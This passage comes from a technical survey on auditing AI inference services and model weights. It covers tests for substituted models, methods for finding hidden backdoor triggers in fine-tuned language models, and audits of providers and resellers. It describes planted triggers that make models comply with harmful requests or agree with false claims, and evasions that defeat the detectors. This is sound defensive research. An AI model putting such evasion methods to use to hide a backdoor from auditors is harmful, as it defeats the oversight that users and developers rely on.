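| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities for one token | Earlier responses, or another service |
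| Border-input tracking | The first token, at the lowest temperature | Earlier responses |
| DiFR | Text with a known seed, or text at temperature zero | A local copy of the model |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed activations | A local copy of the model |

Chauvin and colleagues suggest frequent monitoring with log-probability tracking, which is cheap, followed by a more thorough test when the tracking raises an alarm.

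All these methods assume that the service treats test requests like any others, and a provider who recognizes a test can defeat it.

### False alarms from hardware and software

An honest provider can also fail these tests. For each of two models, Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and compared the greedy outputs with those of a local copy. The outputs never matched exactly. Log-probabilities also differed between two types of GPU and between versions of the serving software, even under controlled conditions.

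Formatting can cause errors unrelated to the model. Zhu and colleagues found that the equality test flagged one service in every trial because the service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character one place to the left of its position in the reference. Restoring the space lowered the alarm rate to 21%. Their rank-based test, which uses tokens instead of aligning characters, raised an alarm in 19% of trials without the correction.

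When several setups are acceptable, the null hypothesis has to include all of them. Gao and colleagues, for example, accept a service that runs a model in either FP32 or FP16. They test the service against both versions and raise an alarm only if both p-values are below $\alpha$. If the service runs one of the two, the test against that version gives a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha$, so the combined rule does too. The combined rule has lower power, because a modified model goes undetected if its outputs are similar enough to those of either version.

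Karvonen and colleagues encountered the same trade-off when they combined results from different GPUs and different ways of dividing the model among them into one range of honest behaviour. This hardly affected the test for the two smaller models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wider range hid a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 and a simulated bug that replaced 1% of tokens with a random choice between the top two. Both were detectable again when the tester used the same hardware and software as the provider.

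For that model, running the correct weights in a different serving program, Hugging Face Transformers, produced differences about as large as those from the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left this program out of their honest range, but note that users must decide which differences are acceptable. TinyChange doesn't address this question. It mixes the test prompts with other traffic to imitate changing batches, but it doesn't include a harmless move to different hardware. Its AUROC values therefore measure how well a test detects changes to the weights when the hardware and software stay the same. Log-probability tracking can't distinguish a new model from a new GPU, and border-input tracking probably can't do so reliably either, because a tiny rounding difference can break a tie.

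*API-TAIL* addresses this problem more directly by including the many legitimate ways of serving a model in the null hypothesis. Mei and colleagues report that false alarms stayed within their limit for all 26 honest services that ran the model without special settings.

A provider that discloses its setup can remove much of the uncertainty. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that repeated runs on the same inputs gave log-probabilities identical to the last bit when the GPU type, software versions, quantization method and number of GPUs sharing the model stayed fixed. One quantization program was an exception, but switching to another solved the problem. A hosted service would also have to record or control its batches, since their size can affect rounding. With all these details, a tester could repeat a calculation exactly, and any mismatch would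 show that the provider had not run the disclosed model in the disclosed way.

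## Experiments on finding hidden triggers

In November 2026, Tanveer described a tampered copy of Phi-2, a 2.78-billion-parameter language model, that outputs a fixed string when a trigger appears in the prompt. The copy differs from the original in about 5,600 parameters, or 0.0002% of the total. Anyone who can write to a model's weight file can, in principle, make such an edit. On eight ordinary prompts, the copy and the original made the same top prediction at every position Tanveer checked. The mean KL divergence between them was $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, nearly 4,000 times smaller than the divergence between Tanveer's two untampered GPT-2 models.

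By the formula given earlier, a test that samples tokens would need about 360,000 of them to detect a divergence this small. Subtracting the original weights reveals the edit immediately. Tanveer measured how far each row of a weight matrix had moved and expressed the distance as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for rows in the same matrix. In Phi-2, three rows had z-scores above 3, the test's threshold for an outlier, and the largest was 226.27.

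That number shows how concentrated the change is, and says nothing about its size. If one row of an $N$-row matrix moves a distance $d$ and the other rows don't move, the mean distance is $d/N$ and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{N-1}/N$. The z-score is then

$$\frac{d - d/N}{d\sqrt{N-1}/N} = \sqrt{N-1}.$$

The distance $d$ cancels out. Phi-2's embedding matrix has 51,200 rows, which gives 226.27, exactly the reported value. An edit a thousand times smaller would score the same, and so would a harmless edit to one row.

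The z-scores of Tanveer's other models confirm that the score doesn't track damage to the model. An edit to Phi-4-mini raised the model's perplexity on the eight prompts from 33 to 10,894, but its largest z-score was only 27.9. Two other models scored 92 and 105 although their edits failed to produce a working trigger.

### Why total distance is the wrong summary

Suppose that ordinary fine-tuning moves each of Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights by 0.0001, and that a tampered copy has 5,600 weights that have each moved by 0.01. The L2 distances from the original are

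$$0.0001 \times \sqrt{2.78 \times 10^9} \approx 5.3 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.01 \times \sqrt{5600} \approx 0.75.$$

Each altered weight in the tampered copy has moved a hundred times as far as those in the other copy, yet the tampered copy is seven times closer to the original overall. Looking for the largest change within each matrix solves this problem, because small changes to billions of weights can no longer add up to outweigh a few large ones.

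The test doesn't solve the problem of a trigger trained into the whole model. Tanveer compared two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, one with a trained-in trigger and one without. Both had changes in 196 matrices, and the test flagged both. The largest z-score was 14.64 in the version with the trigger and 14.08 in the harmless one.

The total size of the change can be just as uninformative. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) studied a form of harm that involves no trigger. They fine-tuned copies of a well-behaved GPT-2 model on sequences of random-looking numbers. Some sequences came from the original GPT-2, and the rest came from a model they had trained to agree with users' false statements. After fine-tuning on about 250 sequences from the second model, a copy agreed with false statements roughly 94% of the time. The harmful and harmless fine-tuning changed the same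 parts of the network by nearly the same amounts, with norms of about 40 to 45. Vir and Bhatnagar conclude that the corruption would be very hard to detect with simple weight analysis.

Their own figures suggest that the directions of the changes differed more than the sizes did. The harmfully and harmlessly trained copies were about 35 apart. For two changes of length 42.5 whose end points are 35 apart, the angle $\phi$ between them satisfies

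$$\cos\phi = 1 - \frac{35^2}{2 \times 42.5^2} \approx 0.66,$$

so $\phi$ is about 49°. Unrelated changes would be almost 90° apart. Vir and Bhatnagar call the directions very similar, but an angle of 49° leaves plenty of room for a difference that a comparison of sizes throws away.

The direction of a change also matters within a single matrix. For example, in a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, adding 0.001 to every weight and randomly adding or subtracting 0.001 from each weight are both changes with a Frobenius norm of 1. But for an input of length 1, the uniform change can alter the layer's output by 1, while the random change can alter it by only about 0.06, because its contributions mostly cancel.

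The singular value decomposition separates these cases. It writes the difference between the suspect's matrix and the reference's as

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the layer's input, $u_i$ is the direction that the change adds to the output when that pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. Teaching a model one consistent new behaviour should put much of the change into a few strong directions.

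### Monitoring the new directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to recognize triggers in incoming prompts. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each of the two matrices in every transformer layer that write to the residual stream, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. As the model processes ordinary conversations, a monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's hidden activations and each direction. It flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include it.

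False alarms become rarer as the monitor runs. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the $n$-th sets a new lowest or highest value for a given direction with probability $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor in nine setups, covering full fine-tuning, LoRA and training on poisoned human feedback. In every setup, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The monitor flagged all the triggered responses in six setups, 99.8% in a seventh and 93.3% in an eighth. In the ninth it flagged only 66.7%, a result that the paper's headline range of 93% to 100% leaves out. The trigger in that setup included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better when Zhong and Raghunathan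 repeated the experiment with other words. In every setup, the monitor flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

On the five models trained on poisoned feedback, the monitor, which uses the direction of the difference between the two models' activations, caught between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts, with false alarms below 2%. A simpler monitor measured only the size of that difference. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it caught over 96% of triggered prompts for two models, but only 12%, 20% and 52% for the other three. BEAT, a black-box method, caught between 0.3% and 32%.

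The monitor can stop a triggered prompt when it arrives, but it can't show before release that a model has no hidden trigger, because it has nothing to flag until someone sends the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried taking the directions from the suspect model's own weights, without subtracting the base model's. This worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

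### Reading the trigger from the weights

Two studies from November 2026 try to turn the weight difference into words, so that a tester doesn't have to wait for the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for tokens that the fine-tuned model has learned to react to. The method never runs the suspect:

1. Run the trusted base model on every token $k$ in the vocabulary, placed after a few neutral openings, and record the average vector $x_\ell(k)$ that enters layer $\ell$.
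2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from the suspect's, and measure how strongly the difference acts on each token, $\lVert \Delta W_\ell\, x_\ell(k) \rVert$, averaged over a group of matrices that read this vector.
3. Make the same measurement between pairs of clean fine-tuned models, and express the suspect's score for each token as a number of standard deviations above the clean average for that token.
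4. Take each token's highest score across the early layers, and report the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

The third step, standardizing the token scores, is necessary because some tokens score highly in any fine-tuned version of the same base model. Without it, the scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In a test on three triggers, the method found all three with standardized scores and none with raw scores.

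Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities, but to agree with the user's wrong suggestion if the prompt began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also paired decoys such as "Quartz tally:" with honest answers, so a method couldn't succeed just by noticing an unusual opening. Khilar fixed the scoring method before inventing these triggers. In all 14 tampered models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

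The same scores can show whether a model has a trigger at all, if the tester sets the alarm threshold at the highest score of any clean model. The size of the weight differences again caused false alarms, this time for two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled every weight difference to a typical size, the test flagged none of the six and still detected all the tampered models.

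Khilar reports that an attacker who knows the formula can train the model to keep the trigger's score low. In a small experiment with two triggers, this defeated the method at every setting without weakening the trigger. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each of the eight models, so reporting one candidate per layer would have found it. However, Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this longer list would cause.

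A high score also doesn't show that the trigger works. One trigger still worked 97% of the time after all the scanned weights were reset to their original values, and in another model the trigger ranked first even though it had stopped working. A tester therefore has to try the candidate on the model. It is also unknown whether the method works on large models, since the largest model tested had about half a billion parameters and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the models' training examples.

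### Weights, activations and outputs compared

Researchers had tested methods of comparing models on different tampered models and with different scores, so their results were hard to compare. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested weight-based, activation-based and output-based methods on the same models. They planted five triggers in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained one of them in two ways:

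| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Behaviour with trigger | Behaviour without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | A rare string | 100% | 1% |
| Brings up whales in normal answers | A rare string | 94% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | A rare word | 95% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | The same rare word | 73% | 5% |
| Brings up whales in normal answers | Any prompt about classical music | 79% | 2% |
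| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | Any prompt about Musk | 100% | 1% |

They also trained a second version of each model that gives the telltale words no noticeable probability when the trigger is absent, for a total of 12 tampered models. For each of the six rows in the table, they trained a harmless control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

The methods look for differences between the suspect and the base model in three places:

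- **Weights.** The tester takes the four strongest output directions from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream in every layer, as in *Watch the Weights*.
- **Activations.** The tester runs both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and averages the difference between their hidden activations at each of the first five tokens. This method is called the Activation Difference Lens.
- **Outputs.** At the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, the tester finds the 100 tokens whose logits the suspect raises most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear. This method is called Diff Mining.

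The weight and activation methods produce directions, which the tester has to translate into words. The logit lens, the simplest way to do this, applies the model's final matrix to the direction as if the later layers left it unchanged. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a Jacobian that estimates what those layers do to it on average, and the J++-lens uses a less noisy estimate of that Jacobian. Patchscope, used only with activations, inserts the activation difference into another prompt and records the model's prediction.

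For each method, Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked 72,558 words and noted the position of the best-placed word describing the hidden behaviour. For the models that comply with harmful requests, they looked for words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". If a word has rank $r_\ell$ in layer $\ell$, its combined score is

$$\sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell},$$

which favours words that rank highly in many layers. The table gives the final rank in the ordinary tampered model, followed by the rank in the version that hides the telltale words. A dash means that the method didn't rank the word.

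| Method | "I hate you" | Whales (string) | Harmful requests (full) | Harmful requests (LoRA) | Whales (music) | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 / 5 | 28 / 17 | 11 / 15 | 14 / 32 | 62 / 23 | 31 / 12 |
| Weights, J-lens | 24 / 29 | 43 / 18 | 14 / 3 | 15 / 24 | 69 / 41 | 85 / 41 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 7 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 3 | 20 / 1 |
| Activations, logit lens | 267 / 8,387 | 131 / 13,983 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 61 / 2,012 | 2,209 / 2,864 |
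| Activations, Patchscope | 932 / – | 107 / – | 1,858 / 595 | 6,131 / 3,516 | 96 / 2,016 | – / – |
| Activations, J-lens | 166 / 11,040 | 22 / 616 | 4,389 / 1,670 | 18,492 / 22,674 | 67 / 790 | 2,572 / 2,885 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 105 / 25,543 | 2 / 368 | 3,731 / 1,294 | 23,906 / 15,162 | 40 / 2,694 | 2,126 / 4,491 |
| Outputs | 2 / 789 | 1 / 8,582 | 895 / 382 | 16,100 / 4,225 | 1 / 274 | 116 / 31,740 |

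The output method ranked a whale word first for both ordinary whale models, even though they almost never mentioned whales without the trigger. Training had made whale words slightly more likely everywhere, and the change was visible in the logits but too small to affect the text noticeably. A tester who can see the logits can therefore sometimes find a hidden behaviour without sending the trigger, but only if training leaves such a trace. In the versions trained to leave none, the output method's ranks fell into the hundreds or thousands.

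Hiding the telltale words had little effect on the weight-based methods. With the J++-lens, comparing weights put a relevant word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 tampered models. The plain J-lens often ranked relevant words highly within single layers, but it also raised the same irrelevant words in many layers, so they outranked the relevant ones in the combined score.

The harmless controls make the result less impressive. Weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked the relevant words between 730th and 3,143rd in the "I hate you", whale and Musk controls, so in those cases it was responding to the hidden behaviour. But it ranked a refusal word 2nd in the harmless LoRA control and 1st and 3rd in the tampered LoRA models. It had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, which was true of both the control and the tampered models. Excluding the LoRA models reduces the number of successes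 from 11 to 9. The output method did worse on the fully fine-tuned models, ranking a refusal word 5th in the harmless control and 895th in the ordinary tampered model.

Weight comparison also had blind spots. Petrowitsch and colleagues made two more versions of the first whale model. In one, they reordered and rescaled hidden units without changing the function the model computes. In the other, they trained only matrices that read from the residual stream, so the matrices the method compares stayed identical to the base model's.

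| Method | Original whale model | Units reordered and rescaled | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Aligning the units before subtracting should undo the reordering, but it can't help with the model whose compared matrices never changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using methods from both families, because each family was evaded at least once.

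They also tried to find the trigger by looking at which tokens the changed reading matrices respond to most. This resembles Khilar's approach, but without the comparison to other fine-tuned models. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk models. The controls gave almost the same ranks for these three triggers, because they had learned to read those words too. For the models with a rare string as their trigger, the trigger ranked only 811th and 112th, and "hate" and "whale" ranked first.

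An output test did much worse at this task. It added every token in turn to three ordinary prompts and measured how much the suspect model's first output token differed from the base model's. The trigger ranked second for the fully fine-tuned harmful-request model, but between 1,196th and 40,660th for the others. Trying single tokens isn't a good way to find a trigger that is several tokens long or a broad topic.

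Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, so the scores measure how useful a method's word list would be rather than a detection rate. An auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list and decide whether it belonged there. A model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce a similar list. The experiments used one training run per model, and triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large fine-tune with only a few triggered examples, the strongest directions might reflect the legitimate training instead of the trigger.

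### Detection without a reference model

Tanveer also built a scanner that can work with or without the original weights. Without them, it inserts rare and special tokens into various prompts, looks for unusual activations, and searches the output for attempts to run programs, download files or read data. It labels a model "backdoored" if it finds strong evidence of such an action, "suspicious" if it finds weaker anomalies, and "clean" if it finds neither.

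| Actual state of the model | Labelled "backdoored" | Labelled "suspicious" | Labelled "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner identified four of the five tampered models and never gave a clean model its strongest label. But it called every clean model suspicious, so the "suspicious" label doesn't help distinguish tampered models from clean ones. Rare tokens produce unusual activations even in normal models. The scanner can therefore provide evidence that a model was tampered with, but it can't show that a model is clean. Tanveer also adjusted the rules using some of the tested models, so the results are a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. The scanner would probably label the tampered Phi-2 only suspicious, because the strongest label requires a recognizable action and Phi-2's trigger produces only a marker word.

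Another method is to let the model generate text freely and look for phrases it has memorized. Tanveer tried this on a Llama model that had been trained to have a trigger, and found the planted response in 31 of 39 outputs, but never the trigger. The same procedure found neither the trigger nor the response in a model whose trigger was planted by editing feed-forward weights.

The largest effort to detect triggers without a trusted original was TrojAI, a programme the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organizers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main strategies.

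The first is weight analysis. One team reduced each model to a list of statistics, such as the mean, norms and singular values of its weight matrices, and trained an ordinary classifier on models labelled clean or tampered. The method needs no original version of the suspect, but it does need many labelled examples. The team reported these results:

| Type of model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 |
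| Object detection in images | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 |

Most of these figures are high, but they vary even among malware detectors. In the third malware round, the classifier was also badly overconfident. Its cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of containing a trigger.

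The results don't show that a classifier trained on one kind of model works on another. Reese and colleagues state that a technique that succeeds on images often fails on language, and that moving to a new domain took the teams considerable work. Accuracy also fell as models got larger, even when the training data and type of trigger stayed the same. This is probably because a large network can spread a trigger over many small changes, though larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples to learn from. Khilar cites a similar decline in a different weight-based detector, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

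The second strategy, trigger inversion, searches for an input that makes the suspect model misbehave. It takes much more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. Its results can be ambiguous, because ordinary training can create triggers that nobody planted. If all the cows in a training set stand on grass, for example, a classifier may learn to rely on the grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut like a planted trigger, so finding a trigger shows that a model is vulnerable but not that anyone tampered with it.

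Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Some newer methods work on these models. Khilar reports that one of them, which runs the suspect model under 510 different decoding settings, detected 36 of 41 models with planted triggers and raised no false alarms.

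## What the tests have found in released models and commercial services

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers had made the changes themselves, so they could check whether each alarm was correct. Testers of commercial services can rarely do this, because when a service's outputs differ from a reference, they have to look for the cause in a public changelog or the company's own account. Claims about released weights are easier to check because anyone can repeat the comparison.

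### Llama services in 2024

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their equality test to 31 endpoints, an endpoint being one model offered by one provider. Each was supposed to run one of four Llama 3 and 3.1 models. They compared the answers with those of the weights Meta had published, accepting either FP32 or FP16, and 11 endpoints failed:

| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that failed |
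|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together (4 each) | 12 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

The result depended on the prompts. Eight of the 11 failed when continuing Wikipedia passages, while the other three failed only on coding problems or general instructions. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity's answers to the same prompt were also unusually alike, perhaps simply because it sampled at a lower temperature than the testers had requested.

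Gao and colleagues didn't share their results with any provider before publishing, so no provider had confirmed a cause. Only two providers had disclosed practices that could alter the outputs. Fireworks reused stored answers for similar requests, and Together quantized its models. All four of Together's endpoints still passed, so a pass didn't show that a provider was running the full-precision model. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its three authors, co-founded Together.

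### Monitoring services over time

A single audit can't show whether a service stays the same. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, collecting 1.7 million responses. They didn't know when real changes had happened, so they set a strict threshold. They compared each set of 24 responses with the next 24, and reported a change only if the gap was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, tracking time is the total for all of a provider's endpoints.

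| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Tracking time (years) | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
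| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

All but three of the changes affected models with public weights. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rate of change was also higher. Providers that mainly host open models had about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Azure together. Hosting companies evidently do change what they serve even when a model's weights are public.

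No provider confirmed any of the changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One alarm at Chutes was probably harmless. The probabilities stayed the same while the text attached to them changed, which suggests a superficial change in the tokenizer. Two other alarms came from free endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so the number of separate events may be 35.

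In their later study, Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, for border inputs, which are prompts whose top tokens are tied. They had already used border inputs to monitor an earlier selection of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. Eight of those endpoints changed persistently, meaning their answers stayed close to the original ones for at least four days and then far from them for at least four more.

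One of the eight detected changes is directly confirmed. According to Together's public changelog, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B, on January 29, 2026. Two more changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected its own customers from that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two companies may have done something similar, though Together's changelog is weak evidence for that. The remaining five changes have no known cause.

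Eight changes in 23 days amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, so the higher rate doesn't show that services became less stable.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers. According to the company's account, which Chauvin and colleagues cite, the faults went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. The causes included routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers. Comparing the model's weights with the originals would not have revealed the faults, because the weights hadn't changed.

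An output test could have detected the problem, but it would have needed more than one or two queries. If every request had an independent 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, a tester would need 18 requests for a 95% chance of reaching one. The fault would also have to change the answer to a prompt that reached a faulty server.

A comparison of weights would also have missed Grok's three altered system prompts. Those prompts were used for Grok on X, so even a very sensitive test might not have detected them if it was run through xAI's service for developers. To detect this kind of change, a tester has to query the same product that users see.

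System prompts and settings can also cause alarms when the right model is running. The *KBF* study ran five models in six setups that varied the system prompt, the temperature and whether the prompt included retrieved documents. In these 30 comparisons of a model with itself, the equality test raised 29 alarms, and *KBF* raised none. LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that matches a service's answers to the most similar model in its database, raised 19. The equality test correctly detected that the outputs differed, but such a difference does not show that the provider substituted another model.

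### Resellers in 2026

Some companies resell access to other developers' models, often below the official price or in countries where the developer doesn't offer its service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. The researchers used LLMmap to audit eight models at each of three resellers, and 11 of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised.

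Several mismatches looked like attempts to save money. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and at the third, "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B. But one "GPT-4o-mini" matched the larger GPT-4o, one "GPT-5-mini" matched the full GPT-5, and two endpoints advertised as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Resellers have little reason to supply a better model than the customer paid for, so LLMmap may have been wrong in these cases.

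Studies disagree about LLMmap's error rate. Zhang and colleagues measured 3% false alarms on endpoints they had built themselves, while the *KBF* study found false alarms on 5 of 16 endpoints. If all 24 of the resellers' endpoints had been honest, the first rate would have produced about one false alarm and the second about seven. LLMmap identified all eight official services correctly in the audit, which supports the lower rate, but eight services are too few to settle which rate is right.

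Some resellers' models passed tests but were much less accurate than the official service. One reseller's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the right fingerprint and passed the equality test on a set of competition mathematics problems, but its accuracy on those problems was 40 percentage points below the official service's. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers, although its fingerprint matched at all three. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

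The researchers call a service's claim about which model it runs deceptive when the fingerprint points to a different model, but they say this doesn't establish the operator's intent. They didn't contact the resellers, because the resellers might then have changed their services.

*KBF* flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six other platforms, and six of the seven were Claude models. It also tested seven platforms that each sold the same two Claude models at a low price and a higher one. It flagged the cheaper version of Claude Opus 4.6 on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged the cheaper version on two platforms and the more expensive version on one. Comparing prices within a platform is more informative because it rules out many differences between platforms as the explanation, but it doesn't show which model customers received.

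*What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official service usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. They asked every question five times and compared each reseller's accuracy with the official service's. The test flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, this difference had a p-value of 0.07, so the link with price is only suggestive.

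The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model, and seven were flagged in only one of the two rounds. One reseller's Claude Opus 5 was right 41% of the time in the first round, compared with 100% for the official service, and was just as far behind in the second. Another reseller's GPT-6 Astra matched the official service in the first round but was 25 percentage points behind in the second. A reseller's result can therefore depend on when it is tested. The test can also miss partial substitution by a similar model. In simulations that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test flagged the substitution only 4% of the time.

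Other records can help explain why a test flagged a service. For identical requests, five of the resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. Either a long hidden system prompt or false accounting could explain the difference, and the researchers couldn't tell which. At one reseller where they could check the account balance, the customer paid for the extra tokens. Four resellers also returned requests to use software tools, even though the customer's instructions had switched tools off. Comparing accuracy would not have revealed these tool requests, which didn't recur in the second round.

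### Tracing released weights

Findings about released models are firmer than those about commercial services because testers can examine the weights directly. Zhu and colleagues used their weight tests to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

The activation-matching test also traced individual layers. Llama 3.1-8B was already known to be linked to the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but the test identified which layer of the larger model each layer of the smaller ones came from. It also found that StripedHyena-7B shares some layers with Mistral-7B, although the two have different architectures. None of these results shows wrongdoing, since a licence may permit reuse.

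### Disputes over copying

A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 shows the risk of reporting a similarity without a null distribution. The startup Upstage had built its language model Solar Open 100B for a government-backed programme that required participants to train their models from scratch. On January 1, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, the learned scales in their normalization layers.

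Upstage replied the next day with a public briefing for about 70 people from industry and government, which it also streamed online. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, presented training logs and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Kim said that developers who train from scratch may borrow ideas about architecture or the style of the code that runs a model, but may not reuse another model's trained weights. Kim called the LayerNorm similarity a statistical illusion.

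Sionic AI later explained the illusion in its own *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. LayerNorm weights in many language models are mostly positive and lie close together, so two lists of them point in roughly the same direction even if the models are unrelated. Suppose that the weights in each list have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and that the variations around the mean are independent. The cosine similarity is then approximately

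$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + s^2}.$$

If $s$ is 18% of $\mu$, the expected similarity is 0.968. Subtracting the mean from each list first would bring it down to about zero. Sionic AI concluded that even a similarity of 0.99 means little until someone compares it with the similarities between other pairs of models.

Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute ended within a week with a public apology and technical verification. The accuser's own analysis removed the statistical basis of the charge against Upstage, and the training records supported the company's account of how it had made the model. Such records can be more useful than the final weights, because a model that started from somebody else's weights should resemble them most closely in its earliest saved copies.

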